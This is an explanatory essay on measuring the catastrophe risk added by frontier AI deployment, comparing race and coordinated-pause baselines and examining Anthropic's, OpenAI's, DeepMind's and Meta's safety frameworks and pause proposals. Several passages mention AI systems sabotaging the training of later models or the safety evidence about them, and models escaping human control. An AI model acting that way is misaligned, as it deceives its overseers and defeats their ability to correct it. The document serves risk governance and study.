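# Judging frontier AI deployment against a coordinated pause

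## Added catastrophe risk and the world it is measured against

The added catastrophe risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the probability of a catastrophe if its developer deploys the system, minus the probability in a comparison world, called the baseline. Companies and regulators use such differences to judge whether the most capable AI systems are safe enough to deploy. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a system can still reach opposite verdicts if they use different baselines. The baseline could be a world in which a single developer holds back while its competitors continue, or one in which the leading developers have all agreed to hold back. Developers have not reached such an agreement, although by late 2026 the heads of several of the largest AI companies were publicly asking for a slower pace.

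### Frontier AI, deployment and catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the products that run on them. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators tend to use computing power instead. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A fixed threshold goes out of date, and the state's Department of Technology must reconsider the definition every year, starting no later than January 2027.

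The same law defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders, and separate provisions cover a developer's use of its own models. A calculation of catastrophe risk has to include both, because an unreleased model used to write code, run experiments and help train its successor could do serious damage. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it handles catastrophic risk, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects the near-term danger of sabotage by AI to lie mostly with systems used heavily inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety.

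Risk also depends on the conditions of use. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for tracking AI risk over time, treats risk as a property of a system in its surroundings, so the risk can change when the data, computing resources or deployment conditions change. An AI model needs one risk estimate when it is deployed behind strict filters and another when anyone can download it freely.

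Definitions of catastrophe differ. The Californian threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model that no human is supervising. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An unsupervised model that caused $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack would meet the Californian threshold but fall far short of Anthropic's. OpenAI may even use two definitions, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the company's other risk framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An assessor can use either sort of definition, but has to use the same one for the risk with deployment and the risk in the world it is compared against.

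A probability of catastrophe also needs a horizon, the period it covers, because people who quote very different probabilities may agree about the risk and only be using different periods. The post *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, gives the example of a biological laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month. If the months are independent, the laboratory has about an 11 percent chance of starting at least one pandemic within a year and about a 70 percent chance within ten years.

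### The subtraction

With those terms fixed, the formula is short:

**added risk = P(catastrophe | deployment) − P(catastrophe | baseline)**

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "in the world where". Both probabilities cover the same kind of catastrophe over the same horizon. Both count catastrophes from every developer's systems, because a deployment can change what competitors do as well as cause harm directly. The result is in percentage points, so a deployment that raises the probability from 5 percent to 6 percent adds one point. The result can be negative, for instance if the system is good at defending people against more dangerous systems.

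The deployment term describes something a developer is actually considering, but the baseline term has to be chosen, and the formula doesn't help with that choice. Suppose a commuter replaces an old car with a newer one. Using invented figures, let the chance of dying in a crash over ten years of driving to work be 30 in 10,000 in the old car and 20 in 10,000 in the new one, and let the chance of dying on the same journeys by train be 1 in 10,000. The new car's added risk is minus 10 in 10,000 against the old car, which makes buying it look prudent, but plus 19 in 10,000 against the train, which makes buying it look reckless. Whether the train is a fair alternative depends on facts that have nothing to do with the car, such as whether there is a station nearby.

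In some fields, regulators have already set the baseline for judging a new system's risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a principle of European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. AI has no such convention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists developers' comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models.

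Sometimes the choice of baseline is part of a definition, where readers can easily miss it. The Californian law excludes from "catastrophic risk" any danger from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. In effect, it measures risk against a world where would-be attackers have libraries and search engines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) states its baseline more explicitly. It first estimates the risk from phishing, ransomware and other attacks if AI gives attackers no significant help, then estimates how much risk is added when all the attackers in a scenario make full use of AI. The added risk from the same attacks would probably have been smaller if the baseline had been attackers who already had last year's models.

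### The race baseline and the pause baseline

The race baseline is the world in which this developer holds back and the others act as they actually would. It suits a company asking what its own decision would change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this reasoning to explain why the company exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a developer with the right practices could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without that developer. Because competitors respond to each other, the baseline must account for how they would react to the developer holding back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, its competitors would move more slowly without it, and the race baseline is safer than it first appears.

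The pause baseline is the world in which all relevant frontier developers hold back together under an agreement. No such agreement exists, so an assessor has to specify whom it would bind and what they would stop doing. Events in 2026 can inform some of those choices. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. They had not agreed on what "slow" meant, and Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China. Later that month, six American companies signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants developers to go more slowly but regards stopping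 or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

A coordinated pause is a joint halt or slowdown of frontier work by several developers or states. A unilateral pause is one developer's decision to stop or slow down alone, which doesn't bind other developers, so the race continues. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August 2026. Anthropic saw no need to slow down at the time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also acted unilaterally in November, when it set a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

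A pause by one company and a pause by all of them may affect the risk of catastrophe quite differently. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer stopped to work on safety while others pressed on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. A coordinated slowdown would avoid that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that it should not stop alone, but 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described the same problem in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not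 to slow down by itself, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as further obstacles.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk above a stated baseline, and absolute risk is the total, without subtracting what others would cause anyway. Added catastrophe risk is therefore one kind of marginal risk. Companies often use "marginal" more narrowly in their documents, taking the risk from other developers' models as the baseline. Anthropic defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its own systems impose relatively less risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

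Absolute and marginal risk can differ greatly. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* gives a deliberately simple example. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10 percent chance of having made it safe enough that it doesn't. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2 percent, and a success is fatal 90 percent of the time, so the absolute risk is 89.28 percent. With two developers it would be 86.4 percent. The third developer's marginal risk, if the other two continue, is therefore 2.88 percentage points.

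One more developer can add substantial risk. The third developer adds little in this example because the other two have already made disaster likely, and another disaster could not kill the same people again. When the individual risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, two such models could double that chance, and that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous. However, developers use similar technology, so their failures may coincide, which would lower the risk that each additional developer adds.

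Assessors reasonably prefer marginal figures because catastrophes are rare and past data are thin, which makes absolute probabilities hard to estimate. They can often tell, however, whether a new model makes a dangerous task easier than existing tools do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a danger in this approach. If every developer compares its model with the riskiest ones already available, each release can appear to add little risk while the total rises to a level nobody would have accepted at the outset. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

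### Who needs a baseline

A company deciding whether to release a newly trained model can measure the added catastrophe risk from the race baseline or the pause baseline. For the race baseline, it needs to estimate how competitors will behave without its model on the market, and for the pause baseline, how dangerous the world would be if everyone had held back. These estimates require different evidence and may lead to different decisions about the same model.

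Regulators may prefer a fixed cap, a level of risk that a developer must not exceed whatever others are doing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk. A cap removes the need to subtract a baseline risk, but the regulator still has to decide whose risk counts towards it. If the cap applies to the probability of catastrophe from all sources, competitors may already have pushed that probability above it, and even a harmless system would fail. If it applies only to catastrophes that one system causes, someone has to separate that system's contribution from everyone else's.

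The problem is most obvious when an engineer has to write a limit into a safety specification, a precise statement of the conditions that a system must satisfy. The engineer has to name the baseline before anyone can check the limit, even one that looks as exact as "The deployment adds less than one in a million to the probability of catastrophe over ten years."

Measured against a coordinated pause, almost every frontier deployment looks harmful, including deployments by careful developers. Anyone who uses this baseline needs to explain why and decide whether an agreement that nobody reached can serve as the standard for judging what one developer does.

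## Finding out which comparison a risk assessment uses

Developers rarely state which baseline they used in a risk assessment, so an assessor usually has to infer it from the definition of a threshold, a footnote, or the conditions under which a company may weaken its safeguards. Anthropic's documents are useful to practise on because the company explains its reasoning at some length and changed its position on competitors' risk in 2026.

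### Anthropic's turn to the race baseline

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic would pause if the measures weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A promise like that caps the risk from one company's models, whatever its competitors do.

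The promise had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. According to Williams and colleagues' brief for GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The company reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

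In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made this reasoning, previously an exception, its basis. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem, the danger that a careful developer will leave the field to careless ones if it stops alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry list by itself, but it promises delays in a few situations that depend on what competitors are doing. In a note on an earlier revision, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

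This argument compares a world where Anthropic stops alone with one where it carries on. That is the race baseline, though the policy never uses the term. Anthropic changed the policy in anticipation of a situation it fears but concedes had not yet arisen.

The industry-wide list describes a coordinated world in which developers keep building, so it doesn't provide a pause baseline. Developers in that world have to make a strong argument that, for example, their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. The list sets a standard of conduct, and Anthropic gives no estimate in the policy of how much risk would remain if everyone met it.

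### What "unavoidably" does

The policy's definition of a marginal risk analysis sets the race baseline before any risk is estimated, because the analysis allows for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Other companies' risks are largely unavoidable for a single company, but not for all the companies together. If two developers each treat the other's risk as fixed, each can correctly find that its own contribution is small, and neither assessment will include the risk that they could have avoided by stopping together.

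Anthropic does attach conditions to this kind of argument. They apply when the company determines that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. It must then publish:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, now and in future;
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
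- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models in use or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

No item on the list requires an estimate of the risk if the developers held back together. The item on advocacy comes nearest, because it requires Anthropic to show that it tried to change its rivals' behaviour rather than simply taking it as given, but an account of that lobbying would not provide the probability of harm if they all held back.

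Marginal risk analysis can also change who must approve a Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of the dangers of its models. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. The duty to disclose applies when the decision rests "partly" on the argument, but the duty to seek this approval applies only when the argument's role is "major", and the policy contains no test for telling the two apart.

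### Two measures in the Risk Reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the rewritten policy, describes the "marginal" and "absolute" risk in each category. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk that the industry would impose if all AI developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

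This second definition uses "absolute" in an unusual way, to mean the risk from an imaginary industry made up of copies of Anthropic. That differs from the total risk in the actual world, where other developers may be more or less careful than Anthropic. The policy also uses "absolute risk" to mean whatever risk remains after the company's own safeguards. An assessor who quotes a sentence about "absolute risk" from an Anthropic document has to check which meaning it uses.

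An example with invented figures shows how both measures differ from one that uses a pause as the baseline. (Anthropic rates overall risk in words, not percentages.) Suppose the probability of catastrophe over some period is 6 percent as things stand, 5.5 percent if Anthropic alone held back, 4 percent if every developer resembled Anthropic, and 1 percent if all developers held back under an agreement. Anthropic's marginal risk is then half a percentage point, and its absolute risk, on the February definition, is 4 percent. Compared with the pause, the current situation adds 5 percentage points of risk. Anthropic could calculate both of its own measures without estimating the risk under a pause.

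The absolute measure is still useful to someone interested in coordination. It is based on what would happen if every developer acted as the company does, so a developer cannot excuse weak safeguards by pointing to rivals that have none. However, it covers only the case where every developer builds frontier models with Anthropic's level of care, not the case where they refrain from building them.

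In February Anthropic rated the risk from AI sabotage and from help with known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that continuing to develop and deploy AI passed a cost-benefit test for society, because this kept the company in a position to do several beneficial things. Some of these, such as making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI, are valuable partly because other companies are racing. An assessor who measured the risks against a coordinated pause but kept the same list of benefits would be mixing two comparisons, one with a world where companies pause and one with a world where they race.

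Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the same broad purpose but covers more powerful systems, including an unreleased one called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company again assessed both absolute and marginal risk and again found that its work passed a cost-benefit test. Anthropic also included a section on how its own progress speeds up the rest of the industry. It raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that AI systems act against what people intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and did not plan to release Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly.

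Mowshowitz thinks "medium" might be a better rating, and points out that no strict definition separates the levels. He also doubts that Anthropic can be objective about whether its own existence is worth the risk. The ratings matter for the baseline too, because the special rules on marginal risk analysis apply only when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high. As long as its ratings stay at "low", the company doesn't have to publish the comparison with competitors or obtain the extra approvals.

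In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document on how its models should think and behave. In it, the company wrote that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. A pause baseline would use a world much like the one described there, but Anthropic did not carry the idea over into either of the measures it defined a month later.

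### Baselines hidden in thresholds

The closest thing to a pause baseline in Anthropic's policy is in a footnote. One of the policy's thresholds concerns models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In the footnote, Anthropic says that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

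This comparison world is fixed at 2023. If a competitor released a model tomorrow that could replace such a specialist, an Anthropic model with the same ability would still cross the threshold. If the comparison were with whatever is currently available, the competitor's release would make Anthropic's model look harmless.

Even so, a world with 2023 models is only part of a pause baseline. The footnote specifies which tools an attacker could use, but nothing else about that world, such as whether developers spent the intervening years on safety research. It also comes from a test of a model's abilities, which are only one factor in the probability of catastrophe, and it applies to only one type of weapon. An assessor can borrow the idea of a fixed date but would have to specify the rest of the pause baseline.

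The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on such a definition. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. The new speed must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year, would have slowed to 4 without AI tools, and still runs at 10 with them. Progress is two and a half times as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than it was in the past. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that it would not count such a case as crossing the threshold, since the trend might continue without accelerating.

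That may be a sensible way to detect a runaway acceleration, which is Anthropic's stated aim, but it would be the wrong comparison for measuring how much AI has changed the pace of AI research. The threshold is also hard to apply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's August assessment with access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

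### Competitor clauses elsewhere

Other companies also let their rivals' behaviour affect their own safeguards. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, explicitly or implicitly, considered risk relative to competitors' models. Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should check the date of a clause as well as its wording. The rules described here are as GovAI found them in October 2025.

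OpenAI's rule was the most explicit. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its requirements in that area. It had to rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and to share information supporting that claim. All these conditions take the competitor's release as given, which is characteristic of a race baseline.

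Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept related provisions, including that it might relax security around a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The company also observed that some protections benefit society only if all relevant organisations provide them. This is a good argument for an agreement, but in a company's own framework it can equally justify doing less alone.

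Meta built the comparison into its definition of critical risk. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under a strict reading, if two companies each released a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would be critical, because the attack could have happened with the other one. It isn't clear how Meta applied the definition in practice. Microsoft and Amazon used a milder version, looking at how much a model adds to the tools already available. Microsoft expressly counted models that anyone can download among those tools.

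### How the race baseline erodes standards

The companies' reasoning has some merit. If an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, an attacker can use that one instead, and a company that keeps strict safeguards on its own model may spend money and time on them without making anyone much safer. Only Anthropic and OpenAI give this kind of justification. Williams and colleagues suspect that the companies also want to avoid that expense because of competition, although none of the frameworks mentions this motive.

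They object first that a company needs to know how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival has protected it, but can seldom verify either. Developers find it difficult to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger protections without being sure that the model had passed the threshold requiring them. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and outsiders can't necessarily detect the rest by using the model. A company under commercial pressure may also be too quick to believe that its competitor is dangerous and poorly protected.

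An attacker needs only one model, but accidents become more common as more people use a risky system. GovAI's examples of such accidents include bad health advice and effects on mental health. A company with a hundred million users that copied the weak safeguards of a rival with one million could do far more damage than the rival had. Even for deliberate misuse, a second poorly protected model adds no risk only if attackers already know about the first, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing by using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models can have complementary strengths.

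These objections concern careless measurement, so a company could accept them all, count the extra users and attackers, and still measure from the race baseline. Gradual accumulation is a more serious problem because it would remain even if every estimate were perfect. Suppose each new release is allowed to be up to 10 percent riskier than the riskiest model already available. After ten releases, the newest model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest model available before the first, without any developer breaking the rule. A comparison with a fixed year would show the whole increase, as would a comparison with a pause if its start date stayed the same for every release.

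Standards can also fall quickly. Once one developer abandons a safeguard, every company with a competitor clause may have grounds to weaken its own, and the least responsible developer ends up setting the level for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than that developer slows this down, but if the developer weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could do the same and still be slightly more protective. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

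The race baseline can still accurately describe what one company can change. But it is a poor way to notice that the whole industry has become more dangerous, so readers need to know when a document relies on it.

### Questions that expose an unstated baseline

An assessor can usually identify the baseline of a risk document by putting these questions to it:

- What are the other developers doing in the comparison world? They may be carrying on as now, copying this company's practices, or holding back as well. Only the last is a pause baseline.
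- If every rival withdrew its models tomorrow, would this model's risk rating change? If it would, the rating depends on the race.
- Does the comparison world have a fixed date, or does it move each time somebody releases a model?
- What do words such as "otherwise", "available", "uniquely" and "unavoidably" assume about people outside the company? Amodei, for instance, begins his case for building AI carefully from a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build it, which already rules out a joint halt.
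- Does "absolute risk" mean the actual total, the risk left after one company's safeguards, or the risk from an industry of similar companies?
- Has the developer counted the benefits from the same comparison world as the risks?

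## Specifying the coordinated pause

An assessor who finds that a risk assessment assumes the race will continue may want to redo the calculation with a pause as the baseline. That requires a probability of catastrophe under the pause, and nobody can estimate one for "a world of coordinated restraint". The phrase could describe anything from five American companies halting the training of new models for six months to every government banning frontier AI for thirty years. The assessor first has to specify who takes part, what they stop doing, when the pause starts, what triggers it, how long it lasts, what ends it, who decides, and how well the parties comply.

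### The terms of a pause

How long a pause can delay frontier AI depends heavily on who takes part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Those gaps may have changed since 2025, but a "ten-year pause" that binds only American companies would stop frontier progress for only a small part of the ten years.

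The parties can stop training new models, releasing them, using them inside the company, or doing the research that makes later models better, and stopping one of these doesn't stop the others. Many proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. If research continues, such a cap slows progress but doesn't stop it, because better methods reduce the operations needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this number falls to a third of its previous value every year. If research continued at that rate, a developer who obeyed a cap of 10^24 operations could, after three years, train a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 at the start.

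Internal use matters more than it did when people first proposed pauses. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to bring about superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), so they focused on training. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026. A pause that began now and covered only training would still let developers use such models for AI research.

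A pause can start on a set date or when a specified event occurs. Companies already make promises of the second kind, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer takes certain steps. The wording of the "if" can move the start of a pause by years. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold. A pause triggered by such doubt would have begun in 2025, whereas one that required proof of a dangerous capability could have begun much later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would make it necessary. An assessor can't use a promise like that as a baseline,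 because they can't tell whether the pause would be in force.

A pause can end on a set date or when the parties meet a condition. If it depends on a condition, its likely length depends on who judges whether the parties have met that condition, and by what vote. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a council initially made up of the US and China decides by consensus, so either government could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to relax them. A panel that could lift them by majority vote would probably do so sooner, and the assessor would then need a different estimate of the risk.

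### Four proposals, four baselines

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. The labs and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that people could keep using systems already on the market, and that a limit on training computation could define "more powerful than GPT-4".

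A pause of exactly six months would have ended in September 2023. The baseline for a release in December 2026 would then be a world whose pause ended more than three years earlier, where frontier models might be a few months behind the real ones or might have caught up. The institute conceded that the coordination it wanted would take longer than six months, so an assessor could reasonably assume a longer pause but would have to choose its length.

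Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a pause that starts only when a model fails a test. As *Response to coordinated pausing* summarises their scheme, it has five steps:

1. Developers or third parties test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, restricts access to similar models and delays related research.
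3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. During the pause, developers analyse the dangerous capabilities and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when the precautions are adequate.

In this baseline, developers keep building and releasing models, with interruptions. Its risk depends on how often models fail, how many dangerous ones pass, and how broadly developers interpret "similar". A narrow reading would stop one product line, and a broad one could stop most of the industry.

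The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, wants something much more drastic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish an "off switch" from a "halt". The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI projects worldwide. Building it doesn't itself stop any project, so a world with an unused off switch isn't a pause baseline. The halt is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades. It might begin with an emergency response, followed by a short pause of months to years while governments prepare a lasting moratorium.

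Barnett and Scher leave open who should control the switch and when to use it, though false alarms would be costly and waiting too long could be fatal. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that an AI disaster might persuade governments to act, but that they might also act before one. Narrow AI systems for problems in biology and medicine could probably continue.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations and restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. The treaty has no expiry date, but conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a record of solving misalignment problems over several years. Assessors who use the thresholds should treat them as the team's best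 guesses.

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, as Scientific American reported. The essay, from the company's Anthropic Institute, argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up. In Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check that the others have stopped. The terms must also specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic didn't propose answers to those last three questions or choose between slowing and stopping, so the essay describes the requirements for a pause without giving a complete baseline.

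| Term | 2023 letter | Five-step scheme | Global halt | 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All AI labs, including all key actors | Frontier developers | As many countries as possible, led by the US and China | Several labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Work on a model that fails tests, and similar work elsewhere | Frontier development and deployment; in the draft treaty, large training runs and some research | Frontier development, wholly or partly |
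| Start | March 2023 | When a model fails | When governments agree; in the draft treaty, its entry into force | Open |
| Trigger | None | A failed test | A warning disaster, or a decision not to wait for one | Open |
| Length | At least six months | As long as the precautions take | Years or decades | Temporary |
| What ends it | Time | Adequate precautions | Justified confidence that progress is safe | Open |
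| Who decides | Labs, or governments if labs fail to act | Varies between versions | Open; in the draft treaty, a US–Chinese council | Open |
| Compliance | Public and verifiable | The public and other labs keep watch, in two of four versions | Inspections and sanctions, with force as a last resort | Labs can check one another |

### The start date

The start date determines which models exist in the baseline. A pause that starts today leaves current models in use, along with the chips and expertise that developers have accumulated. A pause that started in March 2023 removes every model more powerful than GPT-4.

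Moving the start of a pause by even a year makes a large difference. Anthropic's essay compares models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Starting the pause in March 2025 instead of March 2026 would therefore replace the 12-hour model with the 90-minute one.

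Suppose, with invented figures, that a company releases a new system today, the race continues, and the probability of catastrophe over the next ten years is 6 percent. It would be 3 percent if every developer stopped today and 1 percent if they had all stopped in March 2023. The release then adds 3 percentage points compared with a pause starting today and 5 compared with one that started in March 2023. The extra 2 points come from models that developers trained and released between those dates, and would exist without the new system. Using the earlier date would therefore hold a company founded in 2025 responsible for decisions that others made before it existed.

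Returning to the 2023 world is also no longer an option. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights (the numerical values that let anyone with suitable hardware run a model) of many of them, and the team concluded that stopping people from using those models wasn't feasible.

An assessor who wants to know what developers can still avoid should start the pause on the day of the decision. To track how much danger the race has built up, the assessor should pick an earlier date and keep it for every system, because restarting the pause for each release would hide a gradual build-up of risk, just as comparisons with the riskiest rival do.

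A conditional pause starts when its trigger occurs, so the assessor has to estimate when that would have happened. Agreements also take time to implement. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to move all large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, so a pause that formally starts today might not fully bind anyone until the spring.

### One release under different terms

Suppose a developer has just finished training a frontier model called Heron, using 3 × 10^25 operations. Tests found no dangerous capabilities, and its release is due next week. All developers begin a pause today.

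Barnett and Scher's halt covers the deployment of frontier systems, so the developer can't release Heron under it. The draft treaty apparently allows the release. The treaty would have banned the training run, but that is already over, and the text limits further training of existing models without forbidding their use. Both documents come from the same team at MIRI.

The five-step scheme also permits the release, since Heron passed its tests, but the developer may have to hold it back if a similar model has failed elsewhere. If a pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter began today, it would be unclear whether Heron could be released. The Future of Life Institute exempted systems already on the market and asked labs to stop training more powerful ones, but Heron has finished training and is not yet on the market.

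The added risk depends on whether the pause permits Heron's release. Suppose the other developers are holding back and only this release is undecided. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe over ten years is 1.0 percent without the release and 1.2 percent with it. If the pause forbids the release, the baseline is 1.0 percent and Heron adds 0.2 percentage points. If the pause permits the release and the developer would go ahead with it, the baseline already includes Heron, so both probabilities are 1.2 percent and the added risk is zero.

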